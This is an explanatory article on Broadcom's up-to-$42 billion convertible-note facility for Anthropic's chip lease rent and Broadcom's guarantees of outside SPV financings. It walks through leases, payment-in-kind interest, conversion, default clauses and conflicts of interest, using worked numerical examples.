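# Broadcom's $42 billion financing of Anthropic's chip leases and what circular vendor financing does to demand and risk

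## The companies, the chips and how the financing came to light

Broadcom, which designs chips and sells business software, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of debt from Anthropic in place of rent for AI chips. Anthropic uses the chips to train and run its Claude AI models. This is a form of vendor financing, in which a supplier gives a customer credit, or guarantees credit from another lender, so that the customer can obtain the supplier's goods. Makers of aircraft and farm machinery have done this for decades. The size of this deal raises concerns that Broadcom's sales figures overstate how much AI computing people will eventually pay for, and that Broadcom will lose heavily if Anthropic runs short of money.

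Short accounts of the deal tend to misstate when it began, what it covers and how much has been lent. Rijo (2026) examined the contracts that Anthropic filed for its initial public offering (IPO) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* and found that the deal took effect on 31 March, although the news broke in October 2026. Rijo also found that the financing covers only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, not chip purchases, and that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. The $42 billion is the most that Broadcom must accept in notes, though headlines about a loan can give the impression that the money has already changed hands. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, KSL's reprint of the original Reuters story, reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors it expected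 to sell no notes before the IPO.

### Who designs, makes, owns and uses the chips

The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google designs for the repetitive arithmetic that AI models require. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, Google owns the architecture, meaning the plan of what the circuits do, and the software that runs on it. Broadcom turns the plan into a physical layout that a factory can produce, and supplies the packaging, the power management and the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then makes the chip. Broadcom does similar work for other customers, including OpenAI, and calls all these custom AI chips XPUs.

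Who owns the finished hardware depends on how Anthropic gets access to it. Verdict reported in April that some of the capacity comes through Google Cloud and some through Broadcom. Anthropic buys computing as a service from Google Cloud, which keeps the machines, but leases the machines themselves through Broadcom. Broadcom is the lessor under the lease that the $42 billion covers. In a separate financing of October 2026, the lessor is a company that exists only to own the chips. Anthropic uses the chips under both leases but does not own them.

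Google designs the chip, sells Anthropic cloud services, invests in the company and competes with it through its Gemini models. The credit under the $42 billion agreement comes from Broadcom, or from a financing partner that Broadcom may name, rather than from Google.

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors as well as TPUs, and Amazon remains its main cloud provider. The relationship between Anthropic and Broadcom matters more to Broadcom. Reuters reported that Anthropic should become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027.

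### Leases, notes, liens and guarantees

A lease lets one company use equipment that another company owns, for a fixed term and in return for regular payments. The user avoids paying the full price at the start. The owner gets the equipment back at the end and bears the risk that it will be worth less than expected. That risk is serious for AI chips, because each new generation makes the last one less valuable.

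A convertible note is a debt that the holder can exchange for the borrower's shares on agreed terms. Suppose a company issues a $100 note that converts into two shares, at $50 each. If the shares trade at $80, the holder will want to convert, because the two shares are worth $160. If they trade at $30, the holder does better to keep the debt and wait for repayment, which helps only if the company can still pay. Under the Broadcom agreement, Anthropic would use a note instead of cash to settle rent that had fallen due. It would then owe a long-term debt to Broadcom, which would already have supplied the chips. The note facility is Broadcom's commitment to accept up to $42 billion of these notes.

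Banks and investment funds also finance chips for Anthropic, and they usually want their loan kept separate from the companies' other business. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) provides that separation. It is a company set up only to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them out, and it repays its lenders from the rent. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley's *Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026) describes an SPV that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

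Lenders to an SPV normally take a lien, a legal claim on particular property that lets them seize and sell it if the borrower defaults. If there are two groups of lenders, the first-lien lenders collect before the second-lien lenders. If an SPV owes $60 on a first lien and $30 on a second, the lessee stops paying rent, and the chips sell for $70, the first-lien lenders recover their $60 and the second-lien lenders get the remaining $10, losing $20. Second-lien lenders charge a higher interest rate because they take that risk.

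If the chips in that example sold for only $45, even the first-lien lenders would be $15 short. A guarantee is a third party's promise to cover some or all of such a loss. Broadcom has given one in the October financing, called "residual value support", which protects the first-lien lenders against a fall in the chips' value. A guarantor pays nothing when it signs and may never pay anything, but lenders rely on its promise when they lend, so guarantees count as vendor financing alongside direct loans.

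### From a private contract to a public offering

The main dates, all in 2026, run as follows.

- 31 March: the agreement on the notes took effect.
- 6 April: Anthropic and Broadcom each made public an expanded deal for TPU capacity from 2027.
- 9 June: Broadcom (2026) announced a $35 billion financing for Anthropic's chips, led by the investment firm Apollo in partnership with Blackstone.
- August: Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion of debt to fund chips for Anthropic, as Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, recalled.
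- 1 October: Reuters reported the $42 billion commitment.
- 26 October: Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public, and on the same day the banks and Blackstone announced the $63 billion financing.
- 2 November: Anthropic filed the first of its amendments, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- 17 November: Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares.
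- 20 November: the IPO closed.

In April the two companies announced the chip deal but did not mention the credit. Anthropic (2026) said it would get "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, most of it in the United States, and called the deal its most significant compute commitment to date. (AI companies measure the size of their data centres by electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic said it needed the capacity because of its growth. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

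Broadcom gave its investors a more exact figure in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to report important events. Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity through Broadcom, but its use of that capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Broadcom did not define success or say who would pay for capacity that Anthropic did not take up. On that wording, the 3.5 gigawatts is closer to a conditional plan than a firm order, which matters to anyone who uses Broadcom's forecasts to measure demand.

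The same filing mentioned talks with "certain operational and financial partners", from which a careful reader could have inferred that someone else's money would pay for the hardware. Neither statement disclosed that Broadcom itself had already promised credit, although the note agreement had been in force for six days. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) noted that the companies had disclosed no financial terms, so outsiders had to rely on estimates. Analysts at the bank Mizuho, cited by Tom's Hardware, expected Broadcom to take $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure happens to equal the limit of the note facility, but it is a sales forecast unrelated to the notes.

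The credit came to light because Anthropic wanted to sell shares. A company that does so in the United States must register them with the SEC and give investors a prospectus, which sets out its finances, main contracts and risks. Anthropic first submitted its papers confidentially, which lets a company prepare an IPO while keeping sensitive financial details from rivals and the public, according to an article carried by Euronext. Details became public on 28 September, when Wang (2026) reported from a copy of the prospectus for Reuters in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*. Nolan (2026) covered it for Fortune the next day in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*.

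Reuters followed with the Broadcom story on 1 October. It compared the $42 billion with the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity. The notes could therefore cover about a third of the rent. Spread evenly, the lease would cost about $25 billion a year, not far below the run-rate revenue that Anthropic had reported in April. The comparison is rough, since the payments need not be even and Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, but it shows why the ability to defer rent might be valuable. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, described the financing to Reuters as a concentrated bet on whether two companies could generate enough revenue to support it.

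For the next 25 days, the public knew about the agreement largely through what reporters had seen. Dina wrote in The Next Web that the outlet had not seen the prospectus and could not verify the Reuters report. On 26 October, Anthropic made its registration public with 33 exhibits, including the note agreement with Broadcom and a chip lease. The March date and the rule against cash come from Rijo's reading of these exhibits. However, Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including the price of each pod of chips and several of the prices at which debt would convert into shares. SEC rules allow a company to withhold such details if it treats them as confidential and they are not material to investors. Outsiders can therefore check when the commitment began, how large it is and what it is for, but they cannot work out what Anthropic pays for a given amount of hardware.

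The IPO has since gone through. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above the top of its range, and increased the offering to 980 million shares from the 825 million proposed a few days earlier. The offering came to $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported that the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, had used their option to buy another 147 million. This brought the total to about $93.5 billion before fees, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest.

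Alongside the public sale, seven technology companies bought about $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Broadcom, Google and TSMC's affiliate TSMC Partners were among them, so every company in the chain that produces TPUs now has a stake in one of the chip's biggest users. The other buyers were AMD, Micron, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic did not disclose how much Broadcom or any other buyer bought.

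Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion from the two sales together, before fees. That is nearly three times the limit of the note facility, so the company could pay a lot of rent in cash. But the expectation that it would sell no notes applied only until the IPO, which has now taken place.

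## What the $42 billion agreement says

Anthropic filed its contract with Broadcom, titled "Note Purchase Agreement", as Exhibit 4.4 of the registration statement. Rijo calls it the largest financing document in the package. It sets the terms of any notes that Anthropic issues later, and Anthropic owes nothing under the agreement until it issues a note. The chip lease is a separate contract, which Anthropic filed among its material contracts.

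### What the notes can pay for

The notes can settle only an Anthropic subsidiary's quarterly lease fees, and "in no event" can Anthropic draw them in cash. It cannot use the facility to pay staff, buy electricity or rent Nvidia's processors, or borrow before rent is due and hold the money in reserve. A $42 billion credit line from a bank would normally give it much more freedom in how it used the money.

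The restriction is looser than it sounds, because Anthropic can spend the cash it saves on rent on other things. Suppose the subsidiary owes $6 billion for a quarter and Anthropic settles $2 billion of it with a note. Broadcom receives the other $4 billion in cash, and Anthropic keeps $2 billion that it can spend on engineers or Amazon's chips. Anthropic ends the quarter with as much cash as if it had borrowed $2 billion and paid the rent in full.

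Under the cash rule, Broadcom's lending can grow only as fast as its rent bills, so Anthropic cannot borrow the money first and then abandon the chips. If late deliveries delay the rent, they also delay the borrowing.

The contracts also have different borrowers, since the subsidiary owes the rent and its parent, Anthropic, is the party to the note agreement. Companies often put a large lease in a subsidiary so that the lessor can claim only against the subsidiary if it defaults, unless the parent has guaranteed the rent. When Anthropic settles a bill with a note, it replaces a short-term debt of the subsidiary with a long-term debt of its own. Having Anthropic as the debtor benefits Broadcom only if Anthropic had not already guaranteed the rent.

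### The $125.2 billion lease

If the rent on the five-year, $125.2 billion lease were the same every quarter, each of the 20 bills would be about $6.3 billion. Anthropic could make the facility last the whole lease by paying a third of each bill, roughly $2.1 billion, in notes. If it paid entire bills in notes from the start, and met the agreement's conditions each time, it would reach the $42 billion limit in the seventh quarter.

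The early bills will probably be smaller than the average, which would make the facility last longer. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it expected the new TPU capacity to come online "starting in 2027", and data centres of this size fill up in stages. The first amendment to the registration statement also shows rising commitments to Anthropic's suppliers as a group. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of that filing, put the longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and others at $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, excluding leases that have not yet begun. Counting such leases and other later commitments, it put the total for the year to September 2027 at about $45.8 billion.

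The lease is larger relative to Broadcom's revenue than to Anthropic's computing commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the Broadcom lease is about 16% of them and the note facility about 5%. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts one average year of the rent at 39% of Broadcom's annual revenue. That figure is based on past revenue, and Broadcom's sales are growing, so the share should be lower by the time the rent arrives.

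Anthropic blacked out the price per pod (a large group of TPUs wired together to work as one machine), so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether $125.2 billion is a high price or a low one. The redaction also makes it harder to work out what the credit costs. A supplier that also lends can charge for the loan through the interest rate, the rent, or both. If Broadcom had set the rent a little higher in return for waiting to be paid, the published interest rate would not show the full cost of borrowing. There is no evidence that Broadcom did this, but outsiders can't rule it out without the price per pod.

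### Interest that adds to the debt

A note carries annual interest of 9% if issued in normal conditions, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". As Rijo describes it, the rate depends on when Anthropic issues the note, so a breach would make new notes more expensive but would not by itself raise the rate on notes that Broadcom already held.

Every quarter, Anthropic adds this interest to the principal instead of paying it in cash, an arrangement usually called payment in kind. The next quarter's interest is charged on that larger principal, so the debt grows faster and faster.

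If Anthropic settles $1 billion of rent with a 9% note, it owes another $22.5 million after three months, since a quarter of 9% is 2.25%. The next quarter's interest is charged on $1.0225 billion and comes to about $23.0 million. By the twentieth quarter, the quarterly interest is $34.3 million. The debt after *n* quarters is the original sum multiplied by (1 + *r*/4)ⁿ, where *r* is the yearly rate.

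| Years after issue | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 1 | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 2 | $1.19 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 3 | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 4 | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 5 | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

At 9%, compounding adds $560 million over the five years, compared with $450 million under simple interest. At 13%, the debt nearly doubles. The example uses the five-year length of the lease, but an actual note would accrue interest from its issue until its repayment or conversion. A 9% note outstanding for ten years would grow to $2.44 billion.

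Anthropic could end up owing more than $42 billion if the limit applies only to the rent it pays in notes and not to the interest on those notes. If it paid $2.1 billion of each quarter's rent in 9% notes, it would owe about $52 billion at the end of the lease. If it paid each $6.3 billion bill entirely in notes from the start until it reached the limit, it would owe about $60 billion by then, because interest would build up for longer.

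A 9% interest rate looks high for convertible debt. Lenders usually accept a lower rate on a convertible note than on an ordinary one because they can also profit if the shares rise. Broadcom gets both the high rate and the right to convert. The value of that right depends on the conversion price. If that price is far above the market price, the right is worth little and nearly all of Broadcom's return comes from the interest.

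### What Broadcom holds at each stage

As lessor, Broadcom is entitled to rent from the lessee until the lease ends, and then to the return of the machines. When a rent bill arrives, part of that future rent becomes due. If Anthropic pays in cash, Broadcom's risk for that quarter ends.

If Anthropic uses a note, Broadcom exchanges a claim to $1 billion today for a claim to a larger sum later. At the time of the exchange, Broadcom has already provided three months of computing and paid to have the chips made, but has received no rent money for either. Its claim grows every quarter, reaching $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, but brings in no cash during that time. After that, Broadcom gets cash if Anthropic repays, shares if the notes convert, and less than it is owed if Anthropic fails.

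The exchange also weakens Broadcom's position. If a lessee stops paying, the lessor can usually end the lease and take the equipment back. But once Broadcom accepts a note for a quarter's rent, Anthropic has paid that rent, and Broadcom can't cite it as grounds for ending the lease. Broadcom has only an ordinary creditor's claim to be paid later, unless the contracts make a default on the notes a default on the lease as well.

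A creditor's recovery in bankruptcy depends on its collateral and its rank among other creditors. The Reuters story on KSL mentions only one form of collateral, a restricted cash account. Beyond that, Broadcom's recovery would depend on how the notes rank against Anthropic's other debts, including any borrowing under a credit agreement Anthropic filed with the same set of exhibits. Suppose Anthropic owes $40 billion on the notes and $20 billion to other lenders, and $30 billion is left to repay them. If the debts rank equally, every creditor gets 50 cents on the dollar. If the other lenders rank first, they get their $20 billion in full, and the noteholder gets the remaining $10 billion, or 25 cents on the dollar.

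Broadcom may also name a financing partner. Typically, the partner in such an arrangement takes the notes and pays the supplier cash for them. Broadcom would then collect its rent on time, and the partner would wait for Anthropic to repay. Little would change for Anthropic, which would owe the same amount on the same terms. The arrangement could make a very large difference to Broadcom, but only if Broadcom did not promise to cover the partner's losses. It has already made such promises to the outside lenders who finance Anthropic's chips through special purpose vehicles.

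### What conversion would change

Conversion cancels the debt. Anthropic would never pay cash for the rent the notes had covered or the interest on it. Instead, its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. Broadcom would exchange its claim to repayment for shares it could sell on the Nasdaq, subject to any limits on resale. Before the IPO, converting would have left Broadcom with stock in a private company, which has no ready market.

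The number of shares Broadcom would receive depends on the conversion price, which may be among the details Anthropic blacked out. Suppose Broadcom holds the five-year-old note from the example, now worth $1.56 billion, and can convert it at a fixed $83 a share, the IPO price. It would get 18.8 million shares. If they trade at $120, they are worth $2.26 billion, about $700 million more than Broadcom would get from repayment. If they trade at $50, they are worth $940 million, and Broadcom does better to keep the note, as long as Anthropic can pay. If the note instead converts at the market price on the day, Broadcom receives $1.56 billion of shares whatever that price is, and the right to convert is useful mainly if Anthropic would struggle to repay the debt in cash.

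Amazon's notes show how much a fixed conversion price can matter. They have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert at about $3.37 a share, which gives Amazon a claim on 1.84 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the final prospectus of 19 November that those shares were worth about $152.8 billion at $83 each. Amazon made its deal years ago, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value. Broadcom signed in March 2026 and would receive its notes later still, so it would need an extraordinary rise in the share price, or a very low conversion price, to earn a similar return.

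Broadcom would not become one of Anthropic's largest shareholders even if the full $42 billion converted into stock. At $83 a share, it would receive about 506 million new shares, or 3.7% of the enlarged company. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%. At $40 a share, Broadcom would own 7.4%. Any interest Anthropic had added to the debt would presumably convert too, increasing Broadcom's stake.

Broadcom already owns 12.0 million Anthropic shares, which it bought for $1.0 billion in the private sale to Anthropic's technology partners, according to the final prospectus. That is about 0.09% of the company, and the notes could eventually increase the holding more than fortyfold. The notes would be unlikely to bring Broadcom much influence, because the shares from the private sale are non-voting Class N stock and Amazon's notes convert into the same class. A single share owned by the founders' company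 also carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so holders can still sell to outsiders.

Convertible notes can also distort the issuer's profits. Anthropic records Amazon's notes at their current value, so when Anthropic's shares rise in value, it reports a larger debt and a loss. According to Cape Fear Advisors, this produced a $94.3 billion charge in the nine months to 30 September, without any cash leaving the company. If Anthropic accounts for Broadcom's notes in the same way, a rise in its shares could also produce a reported loss on them, though probably a much smaller one.

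### The restricted cash and the default clauses

In April 2026, shortly after the note agreement took effect, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Like a tenant's deposit, the cash still belongs to Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot spend it freely. If Anthropic had issued $1 billion of notes, the account held $100 million, and Broadcom were entitled to all of it after a default, only $900 million of the debt would depend on Anthropic's ability to pay.

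Reuters did not report the size of the deposit, so it is hard to say how much protection it offers against a $42 billion commitment. Anthropic may also have to add money "in certain circumstances", according to the story on KSL. Such clauses usually take effect when a lender has reason to worry. If this one does, Anthropic could have to lock up more cash when it has less to spare.

Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately, which is known as acceleration. A missed payment or a failure to perform another duty under the contract could trigger it. The same defaults would limit Anthropic's ability to pay the accelerated rent with notes.

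If the rent is spread evenly over the lease and Anthropic defaults after one year, about $100 billion of rent would remain. If half of that became due at once, Anthropic would owe $50 billion, more than the entire note facility, even if none of it had been used. That is about eight times the ordinary quarterly rent of $6.3 billion, which Anthropic could have covered with notes, and it would have to pay most of it in cash.

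A breach does not close the facility altogether, because the 13% rate would have no use if Anthropic could never issue notes during a Breach Period. The terms suggest that Anthropic can borrow at 9% when it is not in breach and at 13% after some breaches, and that it loses at least part of the facility after certain defaults. The credit would therefore help Anthropic through a period of slow revenue or heavy spending as long as it kept to its contracts, but it would be a poor safeguard against a serious crisis.

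The limit on notes after a default protects Broadcom by stopping a failing customer from paying the rest of its rent with more debt. It doesn't protect the notes Broadcom has already accepted, and a demand for $50 billion could push a weak company into bankruptcy, where those notes would lose value. Lessors can usually accelerate payment but don't have to, and a lessor that also held tens of billions of dollars of the lessee's debt would have strong reasons to negotiate first.

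### The conflict of interest

Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest", which might affect Anthropic's access to the computing power it needs. It added that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could limit how much computing power Anthropic can obtain.

Anthropic risks having one dispute with Broadcom affect another. If it wanted lower rent on a new generation of chips, or complained about late deliveries, it would be bargaining with a company that could also decide how strictly to treat a breach of the lease. Anthropic could not easily switch suppliers, because the notes cannot be used to pay any other supplier.

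Broadcom's interests conflict. It gains from high rent as the lessor, but as a creditor and shareholder it needs Anthropic to stay healthy, which high rent makes harder. It also designs chips for OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, and has to divide its engineers and factory orders between the two. A large holding of Anthropic's notes might lead Broadcom to favour Anthropic when chips are scarce. Anthropic disclosed the opposite risk, that Broadcom might use its position as lender to get better terms as a supplier.

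### Whether Anthropic has issued any notes

Anthropic had issued no notes to Broadcom by 2 August 2026, the end of the period covered by Broadcom's latest quarterly report. In that report, Broadcom wrote that its customer, which it did not name, may issue notes "if needed". Cape Fear Advisors found in Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on 30 September.

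The final prospectus of 19 November has a table of the further shares that Anthropic's existing plans and securities could produce. Cape Fear Advisors' summary of the table includes employees' options, stock for acquisitions and the part of Amazon's notes that has yet to convert, but does not mention notes held by Broadcom. This omission is weaker evidence than a direct statement, but it fits what Anthropic had told investors to expect.

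The notes seem unlikely to be "needed" soon. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, according to Mowshowitz, and has since raised about $117.6 billion before fees. Together that is nearly $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since, or about ten years of average rent under the Broadcom lease. A company with that much cash has little reason to pay 9% to put off a bill unless it expects to earn more by using the money elsewhere.

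That could change, because Anthropic's computing commitments are more than three times its cash. It will have to pay for most of that computing with future revenue or money it has yet to raise. If revenue grows more slowly than the bills from all its suppliers, deferring a third of the Broadcom rent would save about $8 billion of cash a year. Rent on the capacity Anthropic announced in April should begin in 2027, so Broadcom may not have to accept a large note before then.

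## Broadcom's guarantees to outside lenders

Outside lenders will lend more for Anthropic's chips, and at a lower rate, with a guarantee from Broadcom than on Anthropic's credit alone. Broadcom gave two such guarantees in 2026, one for the $35 billion financing that Apollo led in June and one for the $63 billion financing that Blackstone and three banks announced in October.

In both deals, outside lenders pay for the hardware upfront. Broadcom would have had to borrow heavily to buy $35 billion of hardware itself and lease it to Anthropic. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 3 May, lists $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt.

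### How the money moves

Both deals use a special purpose vehicle and follow roughly the same steps.

1. Lenders provide nearly all of the SPV's money. Other investors may add a little equity, which takes the first losses.
2. The SPV buys racks, the cabinets that hold the AI chips and their networking equipment.
3. Anthropic leases the racks and pays rent to the SPV.
4. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay its lenders.
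5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers part of whatever the lenders are still owed.

The rent has to cover the price of the hardware and the lenders' interest, so Anthropic still pays for the chips, but over several years.

The seller in the second step may differ between the two deals. In October, the SPV agreed to buy from Broadcom. In June, Broadcom described the hardware only as racks "based on" chips it had designed, without naming the seller. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, concluded that the SPV pays Google for that hardware. If so, the lenders' money reaches Broadcom indirectly, when Google pays Broadcom for its work on TPUs.

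### The June financing

Broadcom appears to have originally planned to own the racks itself. On 8 June, it arranged for Apollo to take over certain agreements to buy them, along with the related leases to a customer. In the same report, Broadcom warned investors that big AI customers were asking to lease chips, or "requiring us to purchase and then lease to them full AI racks". By passing the contracts to Apollo, Broadcom avoided owning and financing the hardware, but it kept part of the risk that the customer would stop paying.

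The report doesn't name the customer, but the next day's announcement identifies it as Anthropic. The $35 billion would pay for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity at sites linked to the data centre company Fluidstack, starting in mid-2026. Broadcom presented this as the first transaction of a larger programme, the AI XPV Platform, which aims to provide over 20 gigawatts to Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies through 2028. At the June price of about $35 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. Broadcom could not finance that much from its own balance sheet, so the programme depends on outside lenders.

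According to press reports that Cape Fear Advisors collected, the SPV raised about $800 million of equity and about $35 billion of debt in three tranches, or slices, each with its own interest rate and repayment priority. Apollo sponsors the SPV, holds the equity that takes the first loss, and buys some of the senior debt. None of the parties had filed the interest rates or tranche sizes when Cape Fear Advisors examined the deal.

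Early reports put Broadcom's guarantee at $30 billion to $31 billion, and Broadcom then disclosed a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The guarantee covers the customer's rent over five-year leases. Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks go into use and shrinks as the customer pays, so it should peak when most of the racks are running and fall towards zero by the end of the leases.

The $29 billion is the most Broadcom could have to pay, before counting anything it might recover, and is more than it expects to lose. American accounting rules require guarantors to disclose this maximum. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could sell the racks, or take over the lease, pay the rent itself and use the capacity for another customer. Either would reduce its loss by an amount that depends on what used AI chips are worth at the time.

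TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*, citing a Bloomberg report, attributes the investment-grade ratings of the senior tranches to Broadcom's backstop. An investment-grade rating means a credit rating agency considers default fairly unlikely. Many insurers and pension funds buy little debt without one, so the ratings brought in more lenders and lowered the cost of the debt.

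### The October financing

In August, Broadcom was already seeking a second, larger round. Bloomberg's sources described a senior tranche of $60 billion to $70 billion and a junior one of about $30 billion, for a total of up to $100 billion, to finance Anthropic and other companies. The October deal came to $63 billion, but it covered only Anthropic, and the money discussed in August might have arrived in stages, so the smaller figure does not prove that lenders lost interest.

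Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a reprint of a Reuters story, puts this debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, citing two people familiar with the deal. Broadcom's residual value support covers an amount equal to the first-lien debt but does not protect the second-lien lenders.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
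|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Main providers | Apollo, with Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
| Most that Broadcom supports | $29 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Supported share of the total | 83% | 69% |
| First deliveries | Mid-2026 | 2027 |

Some of the banks nearly withdrew, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* (董, 2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Interest rates had risen, AI lending looked riskier, and several banks thought they were getting too little for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the final weekend negotiating with bank executives. The banks stayed after he agreed to higher interest rates and a stronger promise to cover losses.

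The banks knew who would make the chips, who would lease them and how fast Anthropic was growing, but they still wanted more protection from Broadcom before they would commit. Their demand is some of the best evidence of what the guarantee does. The higher interest rates probably cost Anthropic more than Broadcom, since the SPV pays its interest out of Anthropic's rent, though the lease could divide that cost differently.

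The Journal put the senior loan at about $42 billion and the junior debt at about $18 billion, half of it from Blackstone. These figures are slightly lower than Reuters' and add up to only $60 billion. Banks provide the senior loan and Broadcom only guarantees it, so it is separate from the $42 billion note facility despite the similar size.

The banks want to sell about half of the loan to investors as bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027. Bloomberg expected an issue of about $21 billion, with a term of around five years and principal repaid in instalments. The banks have promised a ceiling on the loan's interest rate. If market rates rise above that ceiling before the sale, investors will pay less than face value for the bonds, and the banks will have to accept a loss or keep the loan.

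Selling this kind of debt had already proved difficult. The Journal reported that Apollo had yet to place some of the June debt with investors, although an Apollo spokesperson said it had placed all of it. Morgan Stanley had roughly doubled the yield it was offering on about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by the computing company Lambda, and still found few buyers. Lambda is much smaller than Anthropic, so the comparison is loose, but weak demand for its bonds helps explain why banks with $42 billion to lend wanted a large company to back the loan.

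### What Broadcom would owe after a default

Broadcom reported its new obligation to the SEC on 27 October in a Form 8-K. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) notes that it used the section of the form for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations. These are commitments that a company does not show as ordinary debt in its accounts. Bloomberg, as 董 relays it, took the formula for the guarantee from a Broadcom filing that week. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must pay

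72.5% of the outstanding lease amounts − the sale value of the racks.

Broadcom pays nothing if the result is zero or less. If Anthropic defaults with $20 billion outstanding and the racks sell for $8 billion, Broadcom owes $6.5 billion, which is 72.5% of the outstanding amount ($14.5 billion) minus the $8 billion from the sale. The SPV's investors lose the remaining $5.5 billion, starting with those who have the weakest claim.

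The split changes with the price of the racks. With the same $20 billion outstanding, it works out as follows.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Loss left with the SPV's investors |
|---|---|---|
| $18.0 billion | $0 | $2.0 billion |
| $14.5 billion | $0 | $5.5 billion |
| $8.0 billion | $6.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $4.0 billion | $10.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $0 | $14.5 billion | $5.5 billion |

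Outside investors absorb the first $5.5 billion of losses, or 27.5% of the outstanding amount. Broadcom bears all further losses if the sale price is below $14.5 billion.

On the reported terms, a fall in the value of the racks does not trigger Broadcom's "residual value support" unless Anthropic also defaults. If the racks became nearly worthless after three years but Anthropic kept paying rent, the lenders would receive their money and Broadcom would owe nothing. Broadcom considers it unlikely that it will have to pay.

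Broadcom's 10-Q for the quarter to 3 May gives the June deal's $29 billion limit and the remedies after a default, but no percentage. The limit is about 83% of the $35 billion of debt. If a formula like October's applied at 83%, Broadcom would pay $8.6 billion in the example with $20 billion outstanding and racks worth $8 billion. It would then bear more of a given loss than in the October deal.

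### What the guarantee is worth to Anthropic

The guarantee helps Anthropic to the extent that it lowers the SPV's interest rate and the savings reach Anthropic through lower rent. Each percentage point off the rate saves about $435 million a year on $43.5 billion of debt, and the saving falls as the SPV repays its lenders. If the SPV repaid the debt in equal quarterly instalments over five years, one percentage point would save about $1.1 billion in total.

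The gap between the yields on the supported and unsupported debt overstates how much Broadcom's guarantee lowers the yield, because the unsupported debt is also junior to the supported debt and would have a higher yield even if Broadcom had guaranteed nothing. If the supported debt paid 6% and the junior debt 10%, the gap would be four percentage points. But if the supported debt would have paid 8% without the guarantee, only two of those points come from the guarantee, and the saving on the October loan would be about $2.3 billion over five years instead of $4.6 billion.

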